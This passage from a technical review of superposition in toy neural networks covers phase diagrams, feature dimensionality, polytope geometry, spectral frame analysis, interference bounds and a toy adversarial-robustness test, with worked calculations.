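The boundaries also depend on the values that active features take. Suppose every active feature has the value 1, as in the two-feature example of Shi and colleagues. Dropping one of two equally important features gives a loss of p. The antipodal pair gives a loss of 2p², since when both features are active, they cancel and both outputs are zero. The features should share the dimension when p is below 1/2, whereas the same comparison for uniform values gave a boundary of p = 1. If the network can output the dropped feature's average, its loss is p(1 − p), and the boundary falls to 1/3. Uniform values favor superposition over a wider range of p because two active features rarely cancel exactly.

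The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the two-feature experiment without biases and adds a penalty on large weights, scaled by a setting λ. The sharing region shrinks as λ grows, both in the calculated diagrams and in those from trained networks. When features are sparse, a fourth regime appears in which both weights are zero and the network encodes neither feature.

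A penalty of λ(w_1² + w_2²) adds λ to the loss of each candidate that stores one feature and 2λ to the loss of the antipodal pair. Storing a single feature of importance 1 then lowers the total loss only if p/3 exceeds λ, so a feature that almost never occurs isn't worth storing. At I = 1, the pair beats a single feature only if p(1 − p) exceeds 3λ. With λ = 0.05, this restricts sharing to densities between about 0.18 and 0.82. When λ is above 1/12, the pair is never the best of these candidates, whatever the importance. Greater sparsity therefore favours superposition only while the weight penalty is small. Weight decay is a penalty of this kind, so anyone replicating the diagram should check whether the optimiser applies it.

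The post's trained diagram was noisy and did not match the calculated one perfectly. The post calculated its diagram by comparing the three original candidates and an empty network, again leaving out the equal-weights solution. In a model without biases, that omission could explain part of the mismatch among dense features.

The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* changes the error term to focus on reconstructing the active features. With this loss, dozens of features fit into two dimensions, although the post is based on only about 30 hours of work and presents its findings as uncertain. One would expect the change to let more features fit, because the original loss penalizes closely packed directions mainly for false signals in the outputs of inactive features, and the new loss largely ignores those signals.

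### When partial sharing pays

Listing candidates by hand stops being practical for more than a few features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al.) instead treats a network's dimensions as a limited resource to be divided among features. It defines the capacity of feature i, C_i, as the feature's dimensionality. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m. If extra capacity never raises the loss and the network can divide its capacity freely, the best allocation equalizes the marginal benefit of capacity (the drop in loss per additional unit) across all features that have part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level at C_i = 1, and nothing if it is already below that level at C_i = 0.

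To solve this exactly, they replaced the ReLU with squaring and changed the task. The target is a single number, Σ_i v_i x_i², and the network has to approximate it by a sum of m squares. Here v_i plays the role of importance, although it is a coefficient in the target instead of a weight in the loss. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

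where k is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally takes a large value. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The two terms correspond to feature benefit and interference in the ReLU output model. Overlapping directions make the network's sum contain products such as x_1 x_2, which the target does not contain, and the second term is the penalty for these. Only the first term grows with k, so for features with high kurtosis the network does better to represent more of them and accept the overlap.

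Minimising over the lengths of the weight vectors gives the marginal benefit of capacity as twice the square of

(k − 1) v_i / ((k − 3) C_i + 2)

The best allocation depends on whether k is above or below 3. If k is above 3, this ratio falls as the feature gets more capacity, so returns diminish and it is better to spread capacity over several features. If k is below 3, the ratio rises and returns increase, so the network should give full dimensions to the m features with the highest v_i and ignore the rest. If k is exactly 3, equally important features can divide the capacity in any way without changing the loss.

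If a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which equals the threshold value of 3 at p = 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 from the two-feature calculation, but the similarity means little because the two calculations use different tasks, activation functions and ranges of feature values.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the boundaries for one feature of importance V among features of importance 1. With six features and three dimensions, the formulas give the following:

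| Density p | Kurtosis k | Feature ignored when V is below | Full dimension when V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.5 |

As features become sparser, the lower boundary falls towards zero, but the upper one levels off at (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. A feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others has a dimension to itself at any sparsity. Between the boundaries, the feature's capacity changes continuously with V. It jumps only when features are dense, going straight from zero to a full dimension as V passes 1. Scherlis and colleagues compare the point where the line of jumps ends, at k = 3, to a critical point in physics, but note several ways the analogy fails.

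### Trained maps with other activation functions

After his replication, Kshitij Sachan, one of the paper's authors, took the differences between activation functions as a sign that some encourage polysemanticity more than others.

The full paper shows phase diagrams from networks trained with three activation functions: squaring, ReLU and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. It covers both its own model, which computes a sum, and Anthropic's, which reconstructs its input. In the paper's own model, the activation function was changed in both the network and the target. The diagrams had the same general shape for all three functions. At mild sparsity, a feature switched sharply from no capacity to a full dimension, and at greater sparsity it passed gradually through a region where it shared a dimension. The theory was exact only for squaring, so its success with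 ReLU and GeLU is evidence for it.

It did less well on Anthropic's model. There, a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large region instead of rising steadily with its importance, presumably because the features formed antipodal pairs. Such pairs violate the assumption that a network can divide its capacity freely, because two features that share a dimension with no others must have capacities that add up to 1. The sharing region was also wider than in Redwood's model.

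With six features in three dimensions, Anthropic's model kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This seems to contradict the prediction that sufficiently important features get their own dimension. The same result did not occur with six features in five dimensions, or in Redwood's model.

The losses from the two-feature case suggest why. Suppose that a network has three dimensions for six features, one with importance V and the others with importance 1, and that it can only store features in antipodal pairs, give them their own dimension, or drop them. Three pairs store all six features, and the pair with the important feature adds (V + 1)p²/6 to the loss. If the important feature gets its own dimension, the other five have to fit into two, so the network drops one of them, which adds p/3. The other two pairs add the same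 loss either way. The important feature should therefore share a dimension until V + 1 exceeds 2/p, or until it is about 199 times as important as the others at p = 0.01. A pentagon could hold the five remaining features and would lower this threshold, but its loss is also proportional to p, so the threshold would still rise as features become sparser.

In five dimensions, the important feature can have its own dimension without the network dropping any other feature, because two of the others can form the only pair, so the threshold is V = 1. The regime of dedicated dimensions therefore exists in both cases, but its boundary depends on how many features are left without a place, and can lie far outside the range of importances that an experiment covers.

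### Diagrams at larger scale

Guo and colleagues also measured a diagram for their networks with 10,000 identical features. Its axes are the number of hidden dimensions, m, and the average number of active features, E = np. At each point, they calculated the effective number of represented features from the lengths of the weight vectors and divided it by n. If this fraction is below 1, the network has dropped some features.

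They predicted the boundary by comparing what a feature costs when the network drops it with what it costs when the network represents it. A dropped feature costs an amount proportional to E/n, whatever the width. For a represented feature, the cost is roughly proportional to

E² log(n/E) / (mn)

because the interference comes from the other active features and gets weaker in a wider network. The two costs are comparable when m is of the order of E log(n/E), and above this width the network should represent everything. When Guo and colleagues rescaled the measured widths by this formula, the transition points for different values of E fell together. With E = 50, E log(n/E) is about 265, although the formula leaves out a constant factor of order one.

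This is the same trade-off as in two dimensions. Dropping a feature adds loss in proportion to its density, while sharing dimensions adds loss roughly in proportion to the density squared, so sharing gives the lower loss when density is low enough. Guo and colleagues also tried features whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks too narrow for all the features tended to drop the rare ones. The width needed to represent every feature increased, because the rarest features contribute so little to the loss.

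*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) maps the ratio of features to dimensions against sparsity and finds that superposition dominates at lower sparsity when there are more features per dimension. The first version of this map contained an obvious error, which showed up in a case with a known answer. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, so none should be superposed. Yet the first map classified 8 percent of features as superposed at 95 percent sparsity and 82 percent at 99 percent sparsity. The networks had trained for only 1,500 steps, too few for features that rarely appear. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

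Undertraining thus produced results that looked convincingly like the predicted increase in superposition with sparsity. A column with n = m is easy to add and would reveal the same mistake in any other phase diagram.

At eight features per dimension and 99 percent sparsity, the study's corrected map classifies no feature as dedicated and none as superposed. The study counted a feature as superposed only if it occupied between 0.1 and 0.9 of a dimension, and here every feature occupied less than 0.1. With eight features per dimension, the average can't exceed 1/8, so the 0.1 threshold is just below the highest possible average. Regimes defined by fixed thresholds can appear or vanish when the ratio of features to dimensions changes, even if the networks behave in much the same way.

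### How far the abrupt changes survive

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean a discontinuous change, without the technical requirement of an infinitely large system. Guo and colleagues use the term closer to its physical meaning. In their networks, the fraction of represented features reaches 1 continuously as the width grows, and only the way the loss depends on width changes at the boundary. This continuous rise does not contradict the two-feature diagram, because a single feature could still jump from dropped to represented while the overall fraction rises smoothly.

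*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. A mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them. Many large language models use this design because it saves computation. In the toy version, every expert is a small ReLU output model, and the router picks one expert for each input. Chaudhari and colleagues drew phase diagrams for two features in one dimension, three features in one dimension, and three features in two dimensions. For each point in a diagram, they trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

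With a single expert (the original model), all three diagrams showed a clear phase change. With two or more experts, most transitions became gradual. One expert usually specialised in the most important feature and represented it with little superposition. At sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7, neighbouring points in several of the diagrams showed dropped, shared and dedicated features in no clear order.

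Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that neither sparsity nor importance causes discontinuous changes in these models. They suggest that the share of experts in use predicts superposition better. But the axes of their diagrams give the sparsity of the whole dataset, and the router sends each expert only a selection of it. An expert that mostly receives inputs with a certain feature active gets much denser data than the axis indicates. Its boundary could be sharp but look gradual on these axes if the selection changes gradually from one point to the next. Plotting each expert against the sparsity of the inputs it receives would test this. Some of the patchwork may also come from training. Even with the best of ten runs, the losses varied more between neighbouring points when there were more experts, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to the instability of training such models.

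The order of the regimes is more consistent across networks than their boundaries are. In the original model, in Redwood's model with three activation functions and in the single-expert replications, the network ignores features that matter little, and sharing becomes more common as features become sparser. The largest networks show the same pattern for rare features and for sparsity. The densities and importances at which this happens depend on the biases, the distribution of feature values, the loss, the number of competing features and the activation function, so a boundary from one toy model can't be used to predict the boundary in another network.

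Elhage and colleagues hoped that every network would have a regime without superposition. Such a regime can exist without a sharp boundary. In the quadratic model, there is no superposition when the features' kurtosis is below 3, and features enter the sharing region gradually when it is above 3. However, Guo and colleagues found more represented features than dimensions at every width they examined with 50 active features out of 10,000. At that sparsity, narrowing the network made it drop features, but the ones it kept still overlapped.

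## Measuring the geometry of trained features

The phase diagrams show when features share dimensions, but features can share them in many ways. For example, two features can share one dimension, or five can share two. Features of equal importance and sparsity should form only a few regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues tested this by measuring the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies.

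### What feature dimensionality measures

The dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The numerator shows how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator projects every feature's direction onto that of feature i and adds up the squares, so it roughly counts the features that use this direction. The sum includes feature i itself, which contributes ‖W_i‖².

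In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, feature i contributes 1 to the denominator and its partner contributes (−1)² = 1, so D_i = 1/2. In a triangle, the other two directions each overlap with W_i by −1/2, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a regular pentagon, the two adjacent directions each overlap with W_i by 0.31 and the other two by −0.81. The denominator is 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5, so D_i = 2/5.

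| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 (twice) | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 (three times) | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.33 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −0.33, −0.80 (twice) | 3/8 |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees from the other. The values in the table are for the height at which its corners spread most evenly over the three dimensions.

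In each row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The dimensionalities of all features can add up to at most m. In these shapes they reach that limit, and every feature has the same dimensionality. Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley explained the limit in a comment published with the paper, using leverage scores from linear algebra. Feature i accounts for some share of the total squared projection onto any given direction, and its leverage score is the largest such share over all directions. The leverage scores of all features add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. D_i is the feature's share along its own direction, so it can't exceed the leverage score.

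D_i omits some information that matters for the loss. Because it squares the overlaps, it does not capture their signs. In McGrath's "confused feature" solution, two features have the same direction, yet each has a dimensionality of 1/2, as in an antipodal pair. Four unit vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees also each have a dimensionality of 1/2, although no two are opposite.

D_i can also be high for a feature that the network barely represents. A column of length 0.01 in a direction that no other feature uses has D_i = 1, so one has to check the lengths as well. Shi and colleagues add that D_i describes only the directions and doesn't establish that any decoder can recover the feature accurately.

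### An experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU output models with n = 400 and m = 30. The features were independent, with importance 1 and the same sparsity, which varied between models. They first plotted m divided by the sum of all squared column lengths. This sum is roughly the number of represented features, so the ratio is roughly the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

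The average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 over one range of sparsity and near 1/2 over another, corresponding to about 30 and about 60 features in the 30 dimensions. The paper reports that the number of input features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, m, and that doubling m doubles the number of features learned.

Elhage and colleagues then plotted D_i for every feature in every model. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with dropped features at 0. There was no cluster at 1, even though the average has a plateau there. They attribute this to the dense data, for which training does not favor the features' own directions over mixtures of them. For example, if a network keeps a random 30-dimensional subspace of the 400-dimensional input, the squared column lengths add up to 30, so the average is 1, but each feature has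 a dimensionality of only about 30/400, or 0.075.

To identify the shapes, *Toy Models of Superposition* draws a graph for some of the models, with a node for each feature and links weighted by the absolute value of the overlap W_i · W_j. Perpendicular features have no link, so a triangle shows up as three nodes connected only to each other. The graph rules out many arrangements that have the same D_i. It doesn't distinguish an antipodal pair from two identical directions, because the links don't show the sign of the overlap, but the sign can be read from W^T W.

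A repeat of the experiment therefore has four steps:

- train models at a range of sparsities, with n much larger than m;
- calculate the length and D_i of every column, and look for clusters at the predicted fractions;
- draw the graph of overlaps to see which features form a group;
- read the signs of the overlaps within each group from W^T W.

Measured dimensionalities can also be compared with those of random directions. For 60 random unit directions in 30 dimensions, the denominator of D_i averages 1 + 59/30, or about 3. The dimensionalities would then be spread around 0.34 and add up to about 20. A network with 60 features at exactly 1/2, for a total of 30, has arranged them much more efficiently than chance would.

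In a comment on the paper, co-authors Tom Henighan and Chris Olah report that the clusters often become cleaner when more features compete for the same dimensions, especially at high sparsity, and when training lasts longer. This means that the well-known plot comes from conditions that favour clusters, and that a replication with few features per dimension or a short training run might miss them.

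### Points on a sphere

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how a given number of electrons should sit on a sphere so that their mutual repulsion is as low as possible. The resemblance comes from L_1, the loss on inputs with one active feature. Suppose the represented features all have unit length and equal importance, and the biases are zero. The feature-benefit term is then constant, and the rest of the loss is

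Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

Minimising this loss means spreading points out on a sphere. Two features stop adding to the loss once they are at least 90 degrees apart, unlike electrons, which repel each other at any distance.

That difference probably explains the plateau at 1/2. An m-dimensional space holds at most 2m directions with no positive overlaps, and the only way to fit 2m of them is as m perpendicular antipodal pairs. With up to 2m features, the network can therefore represent every feature and make no error on inputs with one active feature. Any further feature forces some overlap to be positive, which causes errors even when only one feature is active, so these errors add loss proportional to the density p. Errors within an antipodal pair occur only when both features are active, so they add loss proportional to p². The network should therefore use antipodal pairs until features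 are quite sparse.

For five electrons, the solution to the Thomson problem is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If all five features shared three dimensions equally, there would be a cluster at 3/5. Elhage and colleagues found no such cluster, but they did find points at 2/3 and 1/2 occurring together. The poles are perpendicular to the equator, so they add nothing to the denominators of the equatorial features. The triangle has two dimensions to itself and the pair has one:

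3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3

A pentagonal bipyramid likewise splits into five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2. An octahedron is three perpendicular pairs, so it adds points only at 1/2.

A tegum product is a shape built from smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. Features in different factors never interfere, which limits how many false signals can add up in one readout. "Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that this is also why solutions to the three-dimensional Thomson problem turn up in a 30-dimensional network. The best arrangements in many dimensions may often be products of one-, two- and three-dimensional pieces.

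The analogy doesn't establish which shape has the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues find it unsurprising that an equilateral triangle is optimal for three equal features in two dimensions. However, with unit lengths and no biases, the loss formulas behind the phase diagrams give a lower loss for a pair plus a dedicated dimension than for a triangle at every density. Triangles become competitive for dense features once lengths and biases can adjust. At p = 1, a triangle with squared lengths of 2/3 and biases of 1/2 has a loss slightly below 1/12, the loss from dropping one feature and outputting its average. The cluster at 2/3 may therefore come from such adjustments or from runs that stopped short of the best solution, and the clusters alone aren't enough to tell which.

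### Making one feature rarer

Nobody expects the features of a real network to be equal. The five-feature experiment that separated the loss curves of pentagons and antipodal pairs also shows how much the shapes depend on the features being equal. Elhage and colleagues started with a regular pentagon and changed the density of one feature.

The other four features moved away from that feature as it became more common and towards it as it became rarer. These changes were gradual until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. At that point, the two loss curves crossed and the features switched from the pentagon to the pairs.

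The corners of the trained pentagons lay outside the unit circle because the network lengthens the columns to compensate for the signal that its negative biases remove. A corner's distance from the circle therefore mostly reflects how much positive interference the feature receives.

One can roughly check the factor of 2.5 with Chen and colleagues' loss formula for extremely sparse data. The best regular pentagon then has columns of length 1.17 and biases of about −0.28, and its average loss is about 0.016 per active feature. Two pairs make no error on their own four features but lose 1/3, on average, whenever the dropped feature is active. If the fifth feature is r times as common as each of the others, the two losses are equal when

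0.016 × (4 + r) = r/3

This gives r of about 1/5, so the pentagon should persist until the feature is five times rarer, and somewhat past that point if it can deform.

The factor in the experiment was smaller, most likely because the data was less sparse. At a density of 0.05, inputs with several active features are about a ninth as common as inputs with exactly one. Inputs with several active features hurt the pentagon more than the pairs, because each feature in the pentagon overlaps with all the others, while a feature in a pair overlaps only with its partner. If this explanation is right, the factor should rise from 2.5 towards 5 or more as the other four features become sparser. Repeating the experiment with a lower baseline density could test this.

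Gradual deformation also limits what we can infer from the fractions. The five features of a stretched pentagon no longer all have D_i = 2/5. In a network whose features all differ in frequency, the values of D_i could be spread out even if every group were a slightly distorted regular shape.

### Changing the loss

The small shapes also depend on the ReLU. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, the loss contains the squares of the overlaps, so an overlap of 0.5 increases the loss as much as one of −0.5, and antipodal pairs lose their advantage.

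Shi and colleagues show that for n unit directions in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features add up to at least n(n − m)/m. Any set of directions spread evenly over the space reaches this minimum. For 60 features in 30 dimensions, the minimum is 60. Thirty antipodal pairs reach it, but so do arrangements in which every feature overlaps a little with many others. Training the ReLU output model favors the pairs because their nonzero overlaps are all negative.

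According to Shi and colleagues, the quadratic loss favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU output model forms small polytopes. A large block also suits features of unequal importance. In an efficient arrangement, the dimensionalities within each separate block add up to a whole number, so one large block imposes a single constraint instead of the many imposed by small blocks. Both networks have superposition, so the absence of pairs and pentagons in another network would not be evidence against superposition there.

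### Training on few examples

The experiments described so far generated as much data as training required. With a limited training set, clean shapes can appear somewhere other than in the feature vectors. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU output models with 10,000 features on a fixed set of T examples. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so an example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1 and mostly used two hidden dimensions.

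With small training sets, the columns of W were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the examples, h = Wx, formed a regular polygon with T corners. Henighan and colleagues measured this by applying the formula for D_i to the hidden vectors instead of the columns. When the training set was small, each example had a dimensionality of m/T, as it would in a regular polygon. The network had memorised the examples and represented each one as if it were a feature.

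This works because the examples hardly overlap. Only about one pair in a hundred shares an active feature, so the examples are nearly perpendicular as inputs. Each input is one example, so two examples are never active together, which removes the errors that normally limit superposition. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions could store any number of perpendicular examples of equal length.

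This arrangement requires longer vectors as the number of examples, T, grows. If each example counts as a feature with the value 1, a negative bias has to cancel the leak to the neighbouring corners and still leave a signal of 1. This requires a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), which is about 1.4 for five examples and 46 for thirty. In the trained networks, the lengths peaked at around T = 30 and then fell quickly.

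With large training sets, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. The dimensionality of those five was noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues believe the other 9,995 features lowered it by each adding a little to the denominator. If the ignored columns pointed in random directions and had a length of only 0.0075, they would lower the dimensionality of features in a unit-length pentagon from 0.40 to 0.36. A search for exact fractions should therefore also report D_i with the near-zero columns left out.

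Between the two regimes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear shape, and the loss on new data was higher than with smaller training sets. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes but at different training set sizes. Features began to form pentagons at about 20,000 examples in his networks and at about 5,000 in the original ones, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also varied the sparsity and found that the feature regime began once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. Changing the weight decay didn't move this point, but the rule held less well with more hidden dimensions.

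Memorised examples can appear alongside ordinary features. Jermyn trained one network on 30,000 examples, with a single example repeated five times, and the repeated example replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. Anyone who tests the geometry with a fixed dataset should therefore plot the hidden vectors as well as the columns of W, and check how often the rarest features occur.

### A spectral account of the shapes

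*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix F = W W^T, called the frame operator, to describe what pairs, pentagons and one large block have in common regardless of their exact shape. F has one row and one column per hidden dimension, and renumbering the features leaves it unchanged. For any unit vector u, u^T F u is the sum of the squared projections of all features onto u, so the denominator of D_i is u^T F u with u set to feature i's direction.

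The eigenspaces of F are perpendicular subspaces within which F multiplies every vector by the same number, the eigenvalue λ. A feature's direction may lie in one eigenspace or have parts in several. If λ̄_i is the average eigenvalue, weighted by how much of the feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace, then

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / λ̄_i

By the main theorem, if the dimensionalities D_i add up to exactly m, each feature lies entirely in one eigenspace. The proof compares D_i with the leverage score, which equals ‖W_i‖² times the weighted average of 1/λ. The average of 1/λ is at least 1 divided by the average of λ, so D_i never exceeds its leverage score, and the two are equal only if λ does not vary. The leverage scores also add up to m, so if the dimensionalities do too, every D_i must equal its leverage score, and each feature must have a single eigenvalue.

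Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so they can't interfere with each other. Within an eigenspace, the features form a tight frame, which means that their squared projections onto any direction in it add up to the same total, the eigenvalue λ. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with the triangular bipyramid, in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle and "heads" and "tails" form a pair perpendicular to it. The eigenvalues are 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the axis of the pair. Each feature has a squared length of 1, and dividing this by the eigenvalue gives the feature's dimensionality, which is 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair.

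The theorem explains why simple fractions appear when groups are small. A group of k equal-length features with q dimensions to itself has D_i = q/k. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the groups, since one large tight frame also satisfies it. Different groups can also share an eigenspace. In a network of 30 perpendicular antipodal pairs, λ is 2 in every direction, so all 60 features belong to a single eigenspace and identifying the pairs still requires the graph of overlaps.

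Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tight frame generally fits more than one shape. The exceptions are simplices, such as the pair, triangle and tetrahedron, which have one more feature than dimensions. They identify other shapes by comparing the eigenspaces of a group's overlap matrix with the pattern implied by each shape's symmetry.

Tests of the theory used 3,200 trained models, each with 1,024 features of equal importance and sparsity. The models had between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions (m), and sparsity ranged from 0 to 0.99. The feature dimensionalities added up to approximately m, with the largest shortfalls at high sparsity. Within each group, the dimensionality D_i of a feature was also predicted to be proportional to ‖W_i‖², with slope 1/λ. This prediction fitted best at low sparsity. At high sparsity, the features spread over more eigenspaces.

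A total close to m is weaker evidence of structure than it may seem, because random unit directions would reach about 67 percent of m with two features per dimension and 91 percent with ten. At zero sparsity, a network that keeps m perpendicular mixtures of the inputs reaches exactly m without forming any polytopes. The proportionality test is stricter, but it is also easiest to pass when the data is dense, and these mixtures pass it automatically.

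The theory could still be useful for unequal features, because it doesn't need the exact fractions that unequal sparsity blurs. Features of different lengths can form a tight frame, and D_i would still be proportional to ‖W_i‖² within it. An appendix of *Spectral Superposition* covers models with 1,024 features and 256 dimensions, where sparsity varies between features from 0.1 to 0.9. It reports the same proportionality in a single sentence, but that sentence refers to "uniform sparsity" under a heading about non-uniform sparsity. The appendix has placeholder figure captions and no summary statistics. It also doesn't show which shapes the features formed, so the five-feature experiment remains the clearer evidence on how geometry changes when features differ in sparsity.

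## Measuring interference and the errors it causes

Feature dimensionality squares the overlaps between feature directions, so it does not distinguish a false signal that the ReLU removes from one that reaches the output. Predicting an error requires the signed overlaps, the biases and the values of the active features. All of these are available in a network with known features, so one can calculate an error by hand, then run the network on the corresponding input and measure the error.

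### Errors in a pentagon and a triangle

Suppose a pentagon has columns of length 1 and zero biases, and one feature is set to 1 and the others to 0. Before the ReLU, the readouts are 1 for the active feature, 0.309 for each of its two neighbours and −0.809 for each of the other two. The ReLU replaces the negative readouts with zero, so the only errors are the two false signals of 0.309.

Longer columns and a negative bias can also remove the interference on neighbouring features. If every column has squared length s and every bias is b, the active feature reads correctly when s + b = 1, and its neighbours read as zero when 0.309s + b = 0. The solution is s = 1.447 and b = −0.447, but it is exact only when the active feature has the value 1. A value of 0.5 reads as about 0.28, and any value below 0.309 reads as zero.

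For values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared error per active feature averages 0.064 with unit columns and no bias, 0.032 with the weights that keep the neighbours' outputs at zero, and 0.016 with the best pentagon under Chen and colleagues' formula. In that pentagon, the neighbours' outputs stay at zero until the active feature exceeds about 0.66, then rise to as much as 0.14. The best solution therefore includes small positive false signals, so finding them in a trained pentagon doesn't mean that training stopped too early.

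Errors are larger when two features are active, and their size depends on which two. Suppose the pentagon has s = 1.447 and b = −0.447, and two features have the value 1. If they are neighbours, they reinforce each other and both outputs are 1.447, giving a total squared error of 0.4. If they aren't neighbours, they nearly cancel and both outputs are zero, while the inactive feature between them receives a positive signal from each and has an output of 0.447. The total squared error is then 2.2.

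When three unit columns form a triangle and there are no biases, the model reconstructs any feature that is active alone exactly, but three equally active features cancel out and every output is zero. Shi and colleagues point out that this error grows without limit as the common value rises. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the hidden vector unchanged, so no decoder can detect the addition.

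These calculations suggest a way to measure interference in any network whose features are known. The first step is to feed in each feature alone at several values, then each pair, and compare the outputs with those calculated from W^T W and b. In the ReLU output model they must agree, so a mismatch means there is a bug in the code. The second step is to draw a large random sample, group the inputs by how many features are active, and average the loss within each group. Weighting each average by the group's frequency shows how much of the loss comes from features being active together.

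### A lower bound on total overlap

When n features have unit directions in m dimensions, with n > m, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair twice. This follows from the eigenvalues of W^T W, where the columns of W are the feature directions. The matrix has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m, which gives n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n, which equals n(n − m)/m.

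In two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5 for five features, which a regular pentagon reaches, and 1.5 for three features, which an equilateral triangle reaches.

The bound does give a minimum error under some conditions. If the features are uncorrelated, have mean zero and variance σ², and the network reads them out with W^T and no ReLU, the expected squared error is exactly σ² times the total squared overlap. For the pentagon this is 7.5σ². But Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout reduces the error to σ²(n − m), or 3σ² here.

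For a nonlinear readout, the bound gives no minimum error. The triangle's squared overlaps add up to 1.5, yet its error is zero whenever a single feature is active, because every overlap is negative and the ReLU discards the negative signal they produce. In the pentagon, positive overlaps account for only about 0.95 of the total of 7.5. The bound also doesn't depend on how often features are active together or whether they are correlated. When they are correlated, interference can even help reconstruction. The bound measures how efficiently directions fill the space, and two arrangements with the same total can cause very different errors.

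The largest single overlap, ignoring its sign, must be at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is about 0.20 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. If k features are active with values of at most 1, the false signal in any readout can't exceed k times the largest overlap. Sparse data rarely comes close to this limit, since few features are active and their contributions partly cancel. But someone who can choose the input can activate the features whose contributions add up.

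### The 2022 adversarial test

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples because it lets other features affect a feature's readout. Without superposition, the row of W^T W for one feature is (1, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects its readout. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can raise the readout by slightly increasing the features with positive entries and slightly decreasing those with negative ones.

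If an attacker can change the input by a vector of length at most λ, the most effective direction is along the row, and the readout changes by λ times the row's length. For unit columns, the row's squared length is 1/D_i, where D_i is the feature's dimensionality, so an attack on a unit pentagon moves a readout by 1.58λ instead of λ. The squared error on the attacked feature is λ²/D_i if the ReLU passes the change. This calculation ignores errors on the other outputs, but it predicts that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

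Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks whose length was at most 0.1 of the average input's length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, but this often failed on very sparse data because the output ReLUs were at zero about 99 percent of the time, leaving no gradient to follow. They then calculated the best attack on each feature instead and used the one that harmed the model most. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold compared with a model without superposition, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

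The experiment controlled superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, so both the inputs and the weights differed between models. The attacker also sets feature values directly, because the features are the inputs. In an image classifier, an attacker can only change pixels, and the experiment doesn't test whether a tiny change to the pixels can activate the right combination of features.

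The paper also reports a brief experiment in the opposite direction, using adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs as well as or instead of clean ones. Elhage and colleagues attacked a random feature each time. The training reduced superposition, but removing it completely took attacks of 80 percent of the input's length, which they found unsatisfying. They suggest that stronger attacks might work better. An attack of 80 percent changes most of the input, so the experiment doesn't show that resisting small perturbations requires a network without superposition.

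### Testing both directions in toy models

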